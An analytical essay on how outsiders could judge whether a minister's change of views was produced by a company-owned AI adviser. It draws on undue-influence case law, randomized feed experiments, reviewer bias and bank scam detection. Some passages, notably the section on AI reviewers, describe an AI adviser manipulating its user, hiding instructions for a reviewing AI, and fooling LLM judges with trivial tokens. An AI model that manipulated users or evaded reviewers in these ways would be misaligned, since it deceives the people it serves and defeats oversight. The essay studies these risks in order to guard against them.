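The minister and the adviser are the same in every row. A tester who picks the comparison after seeing the numbers can reach either verdict, so the tester should choose the comparison beforehand or report the full range of results.

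The right comparison also depends on what parliament wants to know. If it wants to know whether the company caused her change of mind, the tester should estimate what she would have done without the company's influence, even if she would have listened to one-sided security experts instead. If it wants to know whether she was well advised, a balanced panel is a better comparison, though she might never have consulted one.

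Among other limits on an AI's influence, Kanwal and Tran would restrict how far it may move someone from a baseline, both in total and in any single step. They add that culture and a person's stage of development affect which baseline is appropriate. Such limits would also restrict good influence, and Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason for having an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

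### Choosing which later self to trust

A related proposal is to protect people's development in advance. *ARC's first technical report* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, is mainly about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to answer honestly about things it knows and people can't see. It also sketches how such an AI could serve people who don't yet know what they ultimately want. The AI would keep them safe and, in the words of a discussion of the report, give them "a locally understandable environment in which to deliberate".

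The AI also needs a way to tell which plans are good. A person today can't judge the distant future, but can compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow. They might ask the AI what happened to each version, learn that one of them went hungry, and prefer to hand decisions to the other. The AI predicts whom that version would trust in turn, and so on through a long series of increasingly wise delegates. The last delegate's opinion guides the AI's plans. The person who judges a possible future is never the person living in it, so Final Bob's approval of the conspiracy videos would not count, and an AI gains nothing by making people in that future easy to please.

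Small errors could still build up over the series. The proposal's defence is that people already run this risk, since they make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow.

Subtle manipulation is harder to handle, because a person who examines who they will be tomorrow may see nothing wrong. The report describes someone who watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer and, five years later, devotes their life to making paperclips. Beforehand, they would have been equally happy to watch many other advertisements, and after almost any of those they would have thought that making paperclips was a bad use of a life. This makes their devotion to paperclips suspicious, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

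In the minister's case, the tester would compare her values with those she would have formed in many possible courses of events, not just one. Suppose she would have been equally content to use any of 100 advisers, but would have come to support detention with only three of them. If the company's adviser is one of the three, the tester has grounds for suspicion without having to find the perfect baseline.

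But rare outcomes can also be good. The report gives the example of air. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, then staying sane in ordinary air would look like the exception. The report suggests presuming in favour of the typical outcome unless there is good reason not to, such as evidence that people are adapted to the unusual conditions. Likewise, the minister might have found the only adviser that showed her an important argument.

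The scheme also needs an honest AI that can predict what would have happened under many conditions. Friedl, Ward and colleagues point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that it may be difficult to design an AI that honestly answers questions about things hidden from the person asking.

The main moral objection, which Wei Dai raised in 2018, is that isolation also ends moral growth. Someone raised in a slave-owning family who deliberated only with relatives might never have heard the case for abolition. Christiano accepts that people need to talk with others to deliberate well, and that these conversations also give them chances to manipulate each other. People could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they would learn little from each other. He doubts that there is a clean answer.

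In a discussion with Christiano, Dai imagined an AI filter that predicts what an uncompromised person would say and flags anything unusual. Someone who honestly changed their mind in an unexpected direction might then learn that sharing the new view could get them blocked. Dai feared that moral progress would depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people thought. Christiano preferred to have the AI judge the likely effects of a message, and argued that an AI as capable as the attacker's could recognise a harmful one. But Dai had in mind an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about ethics and relies on a philosophical mistake that neither the target nor the target's AI can detect.

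### One leader and many users

Estimates of what would have happened without an influence are much more reliable for groups than for individuals, because researchers can randomly expose some people to the influence and not others. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to either the algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts, or a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

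Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm later considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched also became more conservative in their views on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine, though their party allegiance did not measurably change. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these views.

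An experimenter who only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no political influence. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists and that people kept following them after it was switched off, which likely explains the difference. So "without the influence" has to mean that the person was never influenced. If the minister stopped using her adviser and still supported detention, that would not show what she would have thought if she had never used it.

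The experiment also can't show which users' views the algorithm changed. Of every 252 people on the algorithmic feed who rejected the investigations, about 196 would be expected to do so on the chronological feed. If the algorithm led nobody to drop this view, it caused about 56 of the 252 (22%) to hold it. If it did lead some people to drop the view, it must have led more than 56 to adopt it.

A regulator could test the minister's adviser in the same way. Suppose the adviser shifts people's answers by a fifth of a standard deviation, about as much as the opinionated writing assistants did. That shift would be too small to detect in one person's answers, but with 500 volunteers who use the adviser and 500 who don't, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 experiments. Finding such a gap would show that the adviser shifts its users on average, but not whether it does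 so by manipulation or by good arguments.

Nobody can rerun the minister's seven months without the adviser, so the tester can only compare her with similar people. In the opening example, her colleagues' support rose to 5 on average. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 2, her score of 7 would be only one standard deviation above the average, and roughly one in six ministers like her would score at least that high without the adviser.

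Giving more weight to colleagues whose views had closely tracked hers for years would make the estimate more precise, but there may be few of them. She may have persuaded some of them to adopt her new views, which would make the adviser's effect look smaller. She may also have chosen the adviser because she was already having doubts, which would make the adviser's effect look larger.

A group experiment can miss manipulation aimed at one person. The company could give the adviser special instructions for the minister's account only. The regulator would have to test the version she used, with the same instructions, on volunteers who start with views like hers to catch that. Even then, an adviser that had learned her fears over seven months might have little effect on anyone else.

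## Review by a third party

A regulator could learn from an experiment with 1,000 volunteers how the adviser affects its users on average, but parliament wants a verdict on one minister. Courts regularly reach this kind of verdict. When someone has signed away a house or given a fortune to a spiritual adviser, English judges can cancel the transaction for undue influence, which means roughly that somebody misused their influence over that person. Over more than two centuries, judges have developed ways for an outsider to decide this without access to anyone's thoughts.

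Judges applying the doctrine of undue influence ask much the same question as a tester would, though the doctrine covers gifts, contracts and wills, so no court would use it to strike down a bill. In the leading modern case, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), Lord Nicholls quoted an 1807 judgment on the need to ask "how the intention was produced". He wrote that influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will", and thought it impossible to be more precise.

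### How the burden of proof shifts

Whoever alleges undue influence has to prove it. Threats may leave witnesses or letters, but influence within a close relationship often leaves no direct evidence. Lord Nicholls explained that a judge can then usually infer undue influence from two facts:

1. The person trusted the other party to look after their affairs, or the other party had gained ascendancy over them.
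2. The transaction calls for explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it.

Once the claimant has proved both, the other party has to produce evidence that the decision was free. In an 1881 case, a father short of money persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their share of a family settlement for his debts. Nobody could prove that he had pressured them, but he never came to court to explain himself, so the children won.

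In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, judges assume the influence exists. The claimant must still show that the transaction calls for explanation. Otherwise, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, courts would have to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent. The explanation has to be stronger when the vulnerable person lost more.

This reasoning can apply even when the person sincerely wanted what they did. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave away nearly all her property. The sisterhood's rules forbade members to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The Court of Appeal found no pressure beyond the effect of the vows and rules. It still thought she could have recovered what remained of her money if she had asked promptly, but she had waited about six years after leaving.

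A reviewer who followed this model would not need to know whether the minister believes in her bill. The minister confided in the adviser for seven months, and the bill reverses a position she held for twenty years and enriches the company that owns the adviser. An outsider can use records to establish the relationship, the opportunity, any secrecy and the benefit. The company would then have to explain itself, which makes sense because it knows what instructions it gave the adviser and the minister doesn't.

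The explanation also serves as a test. Suppose that 18 of the 20 manipulated officials in the earlier example, and 49 of the 980 honest ones, trusted an adviser whose owner gained from their change of position. Flagging all 67 would give a positive predictive value of 27%. If a reviewer then used the explanations to clear nine in ten of the flagged honest officials, but wrongly cleared three in ten of the flagged manipulated ones, about 13 manipulated and 5 honest officials would remain, and the positive predictive value would rise to 72%. These rates are invented, and a company that falsified its records could get many more victims cleared.

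### What independent advice achieves

The party under suspicion often answers by showing that the person took independent advice. *Etridge* combined eight cases in which a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or his company's, and later said that he had unduly influenced her. Lord Nicholls set out what should happen in future before a wife signs:

1. The bank writes to the wife directly, explains why it wants a solicitor to advise her, and asks her to choose one.
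2. The bank sends the solicitor details of the husband's debts and the new loan. If he won't allow this, the transaction can't go ahead. If the bank suspects that he has misled her, it must tell the solicitor.
3. The solicitor meets the wife without her husband and explains in plain language what the documents mean, including that she could lose her home.
4. They discuss how serious the risk is, and whether the couple have other assets that could repay the loan if the business fails.
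5. The solicitor tells her that the decision is hers alone, and asks whether she wants to proceed or to negotiate better terms.
6. The solicitor confirms to the bank that she has had this advice, but only with her permission.

The minister could have a similar meeting, without her AI adviser, with someone who has read the company's contracts and can tell her what the company stands to gain.

Advice of this kind may not free a person from influence because, as Lord Nicholls accepted, someone may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another's undue influence. The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to satisfy themselves that the client was free of improper influence, and to refuse to act if they couldn't. Lord Nicholls rejected this as "intrusive, inconclusive and expensive". He thought many wives would resent the questions and solicitors would rarely have the evidence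 to judge the answers. Adults may make unwise decisions, so in his view a solicitor should withdraw only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging the client. The procedure therefore reduces the risk of undue influence but does not detect it.

Because the procedure is cheap, judges can require it on very little suspicion. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), a couple borrowed £384,000 against their home, and the bank knew that £39,500 of it would pay off the man's own debts. Three lower courts held that the bank had no duty to take the *Etridge* steps because the loan, taken as a whole, looked like joint borrowing. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a lender must take the steps whenever more than a trivial part of a joint loan pays one partner's debts, since lenders are in no position to judge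 the risk case by case.

A parliament could adopt a similarly simple rule. Any minister whose AI adviser belongs to a company with a stake in a bill would have to take independent advice before introducing it, even if nobody had accused the minister of anything.

### Suspicious circumstances in wills

Judges demand more from someone who alleges undue influence over a will. Relatives may lawfully plead for an inheritance, so the challenger has to prove coercion, which the court will not presume. A separate rule applies when someone who helped to prepare a will benefits from it. In *Wintle v Nye* (1959), an elderly woman with no business experience had left most of a large estate to Mr Nye, the solicitor who drew up her complicated will. He was not a close friend, and the only evidence of her instructions came from him.

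The challenger, Lieutenant-Colonel Wintle, required Nye to prove that the testator had known and approved the will's contents, but did not allege undue influence. A jury believed Nye, but the House of Lords found that the trial judge had misdirected it and cancelled the main gift to him. Viscount Simonds said that a solicitor in this position has to remove the suspicion he creates, which may be so grave that he can hardly do so. If the adviser drafted the minister's bill, a similar rule would make the company show that she understood every clause. But she might well understand and approve every clause and still have been manipulated.

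The Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024) shows how a reviewer can go wrong by adding up suspicious facts. Anna Rea, who was 85 and used a wheelchair, left her London house to her daughter Rita, who had cared for her for six years. An earlier will had divided everything equally among Rita and her three brothers. The trial judge inferred coercion from eight facts, including that Anna was frail and dependent, that Rita had a forceful personality, booked the solicitor and gave untruthful evidence, and that the brothers didn't know about the new will.

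The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because all these facts were consistent with lawful persuasion. Anna felt that her sons had abandoned her, which gave her a rational motive. Her solicitor and her doctor had each seen her without Rita and noticed no sign of coercion, and she had changed the draft will while Rita was absent. Lord Justice Newey also reasoned from the base rate that people who hope to inherit are more likely to rely on affection, gratitude or persuasion than on coercion, so a judge should often start by treating coercion as improbable. He quoted an earlier judge's remark that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian.

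Some lawyers think this leaves too many victims unprotected. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) argues that undue influence usually happens in private, and that the main witness is dead by the time of the trial. It recommends letting courts infer undue influence when the relationship, the suspected person's conduct and the circumstances of the will give reasonable grounds to suspect it. The suspected person would then have to prove that the deceased made the will freely. British Columbia already shifts the burden when a challenger proves a relationship of dependence or potential domination, as Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025) notes. Such a rule would help more victims' families win, but it would also help more disappointed relatives overturn wills that were made freely.

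### A checklist for investigators

Long before any trial, social workers often have to decide whether to look into a relationship. The *California Undue Influence Screening Tool* (2016) gives the state's adult protective services staff a form with four groups of warning signs.

| Group | Examples of items |
|---|---|
| The client's vulnerability | Poor health, isolation, grief or fear, dependence on others |
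| The influencer's power | Caregiver, professional adviser, control of money, access to private information |
| Actions or tactics | Controlling information, isolating the client, sowing distrust, rushing decisions in secret |
| Unfair or improper outcomes | Financial loss, a changed will, gifts too large for the relationship |

The investigator ticks items, adds examples and then marks which of the four groups seem to apply. The form has no score or threshold. Possible next steps include interviews with friends, a medical evaluation, a review by professionals from several fields and a call to the police.

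Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed the tool through focus groups with 33 adult protective services workers, a trial by 15 staff, and interviews with elder-abuse experts and administrators. They left testing its reliability and validity to future work, so their study gives no sensitivity or false-alarm rate. There is more evidence for a related tool, a screening scale for older people's financial decisions, which the National Institute of Justice reports had excellent internal consistency. This means that answers to the scale's questions correlated with each other, which could happen even if the questions all missed the same victims.

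The minister would match only some of the signs on the California form. Her adviser had access to private information and controlled much of what she read, and she changed a long-standing intention. But she is healthy, surrounded by staff and no poorer, because her bill harms the people it detains rather than her. An investigator who looked for a frail victim who had lost money would conclude that she had not been manipulated.

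### Mental capacity is a different question

A panel's finding that the minister was of sound mind would not have answered parliament's question. In England, people lack mental capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Undue influence depends instead on a relationship. *APS Investigations Involving Allegations of Undue Influence*, a 2023 course description from the Academy for Professional Excellence, warns California investigators that victims may have full decision-making ability. The minister would easily pass a capacity test, as Anna Rea did.

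Research on capacity suggests how well outside reviewers can agree when the question is clearer and they can examine the person directly. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) studied 195 people admitted to a Swiss hospital. Of these, 38 were unconscious or too severely impaired to consent. A senior psychiatrist judged 14 of the others incapable. Experienced clinicians identified 8 of those 14 and agreed with the psychiatrist on 96.5% of those the psychiatrist considered capable. A questionnaire designed for the task identified only 5 of the 14.

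Doctors agree least about borderline patients. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimers-Disease* (Marson, 1997), physicians watched videotaped interviews and judged whether each person could consent to treatment. They agreed 98% of the time about healthy older people but only 56% about people with mild Alzheimer's disease.

Structured interviews help assessors agree. Cairns and colleagues (2005) found that two interviewers who used one with psychiatric inpatients in London reached a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* also reports excellent agreement between raters. A structured review of the minister's case might likewise help panel members agree, but they could still all be wrong.

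### When reviewers approve of the change

One likely source of shared error is that people judge a change in someone's values to be authentic when they like its direction. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this in *Value Judgments and the True Self*. In their first study, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed, and more often said that a change reflected the person's true self (who they are deep down) when it was morally good than when it was bad.

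The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. Each side was more likely to see the true self in a change towards its own values. In the third study, a man's beliefs about homosexuality conflicted with his feelings. Participants didn't consistently assign either the beliefs or the feelings to his true self, but tended to choose whichever they considered good.

De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found the same preference for good changes among participants in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity. These were judgments about short stories, so reviewers with months of transcripts might do better. But the evidence about a real minister is often ambiguous, which makes it easier for reviewers to follow their sympathies.

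The bias matters most for panels whose members share a political outlook. Suppose a reviewer who opposes detention flags 80% of the people who were manipulated into supporting it and 40% of those who came to support it honestly, while a reviewer who supports detention flags 40% and 10%. Three reviewers judge each case independently and decide by majority.

| Panel | Manipulated converts flagged | Honest converts flagged |
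|---|---|---|
| Three opponents of detention | 90% | 35% |
| Three supporters of detention | 35% | 3% |

The opponents would be about twelve times as likely as the other panel to flag an honest minister, although both panels could be acting in good faith. Adding more members with the same outlook would not remove the bias.

Parliament could require at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy to agree before a panel flags anyone, though the panel would then miss more victims. It could also give a separate panel the same file with the direction reversed, so that the minister had moved from supporting detention to opposing it. If the two panels reached different verdicts, the reviewers were probably judging the policy. Hiding the direction would be better, but nearly all reviewers would recognise a famous minister's bill.

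### Who can review a very powerful person

The people best placed to notice a change in a leader often owe their jobs to that leader. Under the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to do the job, but the president chose most of them. In Britain, the prime minister appoints the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and decides what happens to ministers who break the rules. A minister's civil servants would have to consider their careers before telling her that a company might be controlling her.

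Lord Nicholls faced a milder version of this problem in *Etridge*, because the wife's solicitor often worked for her husband too. He recognised that she might speak less freely, and that the solicitor might unconsciously put her interests second. He allowed the arrangement anyway, mainly because a separate solicitor would cost more and some wives would prefer one they knew. Cost is a much weaker reason to allow a shared adviser when the decision concerns a law that could imprison thousands of people.

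Reviewers can also be independent of the minister but not of the company. If they use the same AI adviser or read reports from the think tank the company funds, they may find her new view natural, and even honest experts could clear her for this reason alone. At least some reviewers should therefore get their information from other sources, and the panel should record what each member has read on the subject and who paid for it.

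The company may also try to influence the reviewers deliberately. With a permanent panel of five, it would have to win over only three people, and it would know the members' names in advance. Suppose parliament instead drew five reviewers at random from a pool of 60, of whom the company had already won over six. The chance that these six would supply a majority of the panel is about 0.5%. There is still a 42% chance that at least one of them would be on the panel and could tell the company what evidence it had. Random selection helps only if the company can't influence the whole pool at once, for example through an AI system that all the reviewers use.

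Reviewers who work for an interested party have a conflict of interest. For instance, bank staff who question a customer about a suspicious payment must weigh the customer's protection against the bank's wish to keep the customer.

### Using an AI as a reviewer

An AI reviewer could read seven months of conversations and apply the same instructions to 1,000 officials. It could also repeat the reversed-direction check many times with no memory of its earlier verdict, while a human panel can't forget the original case. But the tests by Jiang and colleagues showed that AI detectors still make many mistakes about whether a reply exploits someone's weakness.

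Several AI reviewers may be less independent of one another than they seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A reviewer built on the same model as the minister's adviser might therefore judge the adviser's one-sided account of detention to be balanced.

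The reviewer must also read text that the suspected manipulator wrote. An adviser could fill its replies with careful-sounding caveats meant for a future reviewer, or hide instructions to that reviewer in a document. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) showed that AI judges sometimes accepted answers that contained only a punctuation mark or an opening phrase promising step-by-step reasoning. Newer models may resist those tricks, but a company could try thousands of others on a copy of the reviewer before releasing its adviser.

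Whoever controls the reviewer would gain some power over every official it examines. A hostile government could instruct the reviewer to find manipulation whenever the government's opponents change their minds, much as people have used claims of brainwashing in court against unpopular religions. Independent groups could test the reviewer with made-up cases in which they know who was manipulated, including reversed versions of each case. Rules could also require the reviewer to quote the passages that support each flag and any that count against it, so that the human panel can read them before the AI's conclusion.

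## How banks detect customers acting under a scammer's influence

Banks already try to detect, across millions of payments a day, whether a customer's judgement is under someone else's influence. They are trying to stop authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending money. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, counted 248,070 cases in Britain in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, 19% more than in 2024.

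In unauthorised fraud, a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal this way in 2025, partly by checking who was paying. Such checks don't help with authorised fraud, because the real customer is paying with their own phone, password and face. *Scam prevention, detection and response by the four major banks* (2023), a report by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, found that the country's four largest banks had stopped only about 13% of their customers' scam payments. ASIC put the share at other Australian banks at 19% by value in 2022–23, with large differences between banks.

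Customers may also mislead the bank. *Scammers pose as the National Crime Agency to steal £30,000 from Lloyds*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes how Miss P went to her branch to transfer £30,000 to an account controlled by criminals, who had coached her to say that she didn't want all her savings in one place. Lloyds says its staff followed the correct procedures and had no cause for concern, while Miss P says nobody asked her anything. When she tried to move more money the next day, staff blocked the payment and asked her to sit down with them, and the scam quickly came to light.

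Miss P wanted to make the transfer, whereas a thief takes money against the owner's wishes. If the bank had asked whether she was sure, she could truthfully have said yes. Similarly, the justice minister sincerely wants her bill.

Which?'s *The Psychology of Scams*, based on interviews with 20 victims in 2022, found that many had been exhausted, worried or distracted when the scammer reached them. Often they had still questioned the scammer or tried to check the story. The scammers got them to pay mainly by creating urgency and coaching them past the bank's warnings.

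Most scams change what people believe without changing what they value. Someone who sends their savings to a fake investment firm still wants to keep the money. Romance scams are closer to the minister's case because the victim comes to care deeply about someone who doesn't exist and may put that person's needs above their own security.

Scams in which the customer pays the wrong person fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025, according to UK Finance. A home buyer, for instance, may mean to pay a solicitor but use account details that a criminal has sent. Banks can catch some of these payments by checking whether the name matches the account. Losses from the other authorised scams rose by 35% in 2025. In these, the customer pays the person they meant to pay, such as a fake investment adviser, but is wrong about what that person will do with the money. Likewise,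 the minister knows which company supplies her adviser but may be wrong about what it is doing.

### What a bank can see

A bank usually can't see how the scammer persuaded the customer. An investigator at the Australian bank NAB says in *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* that banks don't know about a criminal's calls and messages until the customer tries to pay. Banks have to rely on indirect signs, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

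| Sign | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A large payment to a new payee | The customer is sending savings to a stranger | They are buying a car |
| A receiving account that collects money from many people and empties quickly | A mule account, which criminals use to move stolen money | A small business is paying its suppliers |
| Long pauses, or a phone call during the payment | Someone is dictating each step | A relative is helping with the app |
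| Changed answers to the bank's questions | The customer is looking for the answers that release the payment | They misread a question |
| A vague or rehearsed explanation in conversation | Someone has supplied a cover story | They think it is none of the bank's business |

Comparing a payment with the customer's past payments is much like comparing the minister's views with her earlier commitments, and it fails in a similar way. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones harder to spot. It also reports that victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening. By the fifth payment, the scammer is a familiar payee, so paying them looks normal.

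Signs in the account receiving the money are harder for a scammer to hide by coaching the victim, because these signs don't depend on what the victim says or does. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, collected data from 23 British payment firms. Since 2023, many had improved their monitoring of incoming payments and bought outside tools for finding mule accounts. They need to act quickly, because after October 2024 the victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund.

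A mobile network can show whether a customer was on a call while paying, and UK Finance describes a scheme called Scams Signal in which networks send banks real-time signals. Independent evidence on signs such as hesitation is scarce. BioCatch sells behavioural detection to banks, and its *Scam prevention* reports 7,950 cases in which the system blocked a payment and the customer then reversed their answers to get it through. Of these customers, 240, or 3%, fell victim to a scam. Some of the others may not yet have found out that they were scammed, but most were probably making honest payments.

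Frontier Economics counted about 35,000 scam payments a month on Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, which handles roughly five billion payments a year. That is a base rate of about one known scam in 12,000 payments. A detector that caught 80% of scam payments and wrongly flagged only one honest payment in 1,000 would flag 800 scams and about 12,000 honest payments out of every 12 million, so only about 6% of its flags would be scams. Over a year, it would interrupt about five million honest payments.

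Nobody has published figures for Britain as a whole on what share of held payments are genuine. Frontier Economics says in its technical report that firms gave it no comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine. One firm said it had frozen more payments than ever before, and another said it now stops fewer genuine payments than when the current rules began. Some firms apply extra checks to older customers with large balances, which may catch more scams but also means that older customers making genuine payments face more questions about their own money.

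The burden can be large for payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Payment Expert's *Locked out* (2026) cites a survey by the UK Cryptoasset Business Council, an industry group, in which British banks blocked or delayed about 40% of crypto transactions. The group has an interest in fewer checks, and the figure doesn't distinguish scams from honest purchases. Banks have reason to worry, though, since Frontier Economics estimates that scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025.

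### Whether warnings work

Once a bank suspects a scam, its cheapest response is an on-screen warning. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports an online experiment that tested several warning designs and was completed by 8,958 British adults. Each participant used a mock banking app to handle three requests for money: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax payment. One was a scam and contained clues to the fraud. Participants had an incentive to make the honest payments and avoid the fraudulent one.

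Compared with ordinary bank warnings, warnings that stressed how much people could lose, or what others do, cut the share who fell for the scam by 18%. They made no significant difference when the scam came third, which suggests people had begun to ignore them. A different design showed warnings mainly on suspicious payments and added prominent buttons to cancel or postpone. It cut the share by 81%, and by 94% when the scam came third.

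The buttons may help people who already have doubts but find it awkward to stop. But nobody in the experiment had a scammer on the phone telling them which button to press, or had spent months falling in love with the payee. UK Finance says that people who believe in an investment are likely to pay regardless of warnings.

Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments* reports that National Australia Bank (NAB) customers abandoned payments worth A$26 million in one December after receiving alerts, but the figure doesn't show how many of those payments were scams. The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers* reports that letters from Australia's consumer regulator to likely victims cut risky transfers by 75%, though the study didn't establish which wording worked best.

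Akesson and colleagues explain that a trial in a live banking app might need many millions of payments, because fraud is rare and victims don't always report it. Researchers can reduce that number by focusing on people at risk. The registered plan for *How to Combat Cyber Scams?* does this for part of its sample, randomly assigning different interventions to about 150,000 users of a Chinese payment platform.

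### Talking to the customer

If a warning fails, someone at the bank can talk to the customer. Specialist staff told Frontier Economics that they often have to speak to customers directly to get them to reconsider, which they call "breaking the spell". In a conversation, staff can go beyond the questions that the scammer has prepared the customer to answer. They can ask how the customer met the payee, whether anyone told them what to say, and whether they have withdrawn any of their supposed profits.

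Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam can call the police. UK Finance describes a couple who had paid roofers £16,000 and returned to their bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the couple in a van and were waiting outside. In 2025, staff made 12,034 emergency calls, which led to 136 arrests and stopped £58.8 million from reaching criminals. These totals don't include the number of false alarms.

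The best-known evaluation of staff training is of BankSafe, an online course created by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The course uses games to teach bank and credit union staff how to prevent the financial exploitation of older customers. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology evaluated it in a six-month pilot covering 82 financial institutions and about 500 branches in 11 US states. According to AARP, the researchers compared staff who had taken the course with a control group who hadn't.

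Trained staff reported exploitation at four times the rate of the control group and saved 16 times as much money in total and 12 times as much per person. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that the trained staff saved nearly $1 million and the control group saved $54,384.

The trained staff saved about $870,000, sixteen times the control group's $54,384, but more than half of that appears to come from one customer who would have lost $500,000. Without that customer, they would have saved around $370,000, which is still about seven times as much as the control group. A handful of big cases can easily distort a six-month total. The higher reporting rate is also ambiguous, because trained staff may have both found more victims and suspected more customers who were not being scammed.

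AARP (2026) estimates that BankSafe saved $133 million in 2025. The estimate relies on the earlier study and on figures that institutions reported themselves, so it isn't a new test of whether the course works.

### Delaying a payment or refunding it

A bank that still suspects a scam after talking to the customer has to decide whether to make the payment anyway. Fiona Philipp sent £700,000 abroad on a scammer's instructions. In her case, the UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear order promptly, without judging whether the payment is wise. Parliament and regulators have since given British banks more room to intervene.

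Since 30 October 2024, a British payment firm has been able to hold a payment for up to four business days. Previously, it had to deliver the money by the end of the next business day. According to FCA guidance, the firm needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) lists the main safeguards. The firm must have its grounds by the end of the first business day, wait no longer than necessary and use the time only to decide whether to make the payment. It must also tell the customer about the delay and is liable for any resulting interest or charges.

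This delay applies only to suspicious payments, unlike many cooling-off periods, and the bank is supposed to use it to investigate. Four days is enough to call the customer or ask the receiving bank about the account, though the scammer can keep talking to the customer in the meantime.

It isn't clear how often firms use the power. A Treasury minister who was asked for figures in June 2026 said the department doesn't collect them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Payments* (2026).

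Britain has also changed who bears the loss when a customer is tricked into approving a payment. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims of this authorised fraud within the country, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly careless, for example by ignoring a specific warning, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months victims got back 88% of the money in qualifying claims, or £316 million, and that firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care.

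Receiving banks had rarely paid victims before, so the rules gave them a new reason to look for mule accounts. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of scams on Faster Payments was about 21% lower after the rules took effect than in 2023. It fell most at the firms that had previously had the most fraud, which suggests that the rules helped. But the rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

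UK Finance reported a 19% rise in losses for 2025, which seems to contradict this, but the two organisations date scams differently. Frontier Economics uses the date the customer paid, while UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim. Many claims closed in 2025 must concern investment scams from before the rules. Frontier Economics can't yet say whether slow scams of this kind have declined.

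Some criminals may have moved to payments the rules don't cover. Losses from scam payments sent abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That increase is about half the £73 million annual fall Frontier Economics measured within Britain, though other causes probably contributed to both changes.

### Holds and trusted contacts in the United States

American brokerage firms can delay suspicious transactions for much longer. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, lets a firm place a temporary hold when it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. As amended in 2022, the rule allows a hold of 15 business days, which the firm can extend by 10 if its own review supports the suspicion, and by another 30 if it has reported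 the matter to a state authority or a court. Firms don't have to place holds, but if they do, they must start a review immediately and keep records.

FINRA also requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each customer. The firm may call this person if it suspects exploitation or can't reach the customer, but the contact has no power over the account. After placing a hold, the firm must normally notify the trusted contact within two business days, unless it suspects that person of the exploitation.

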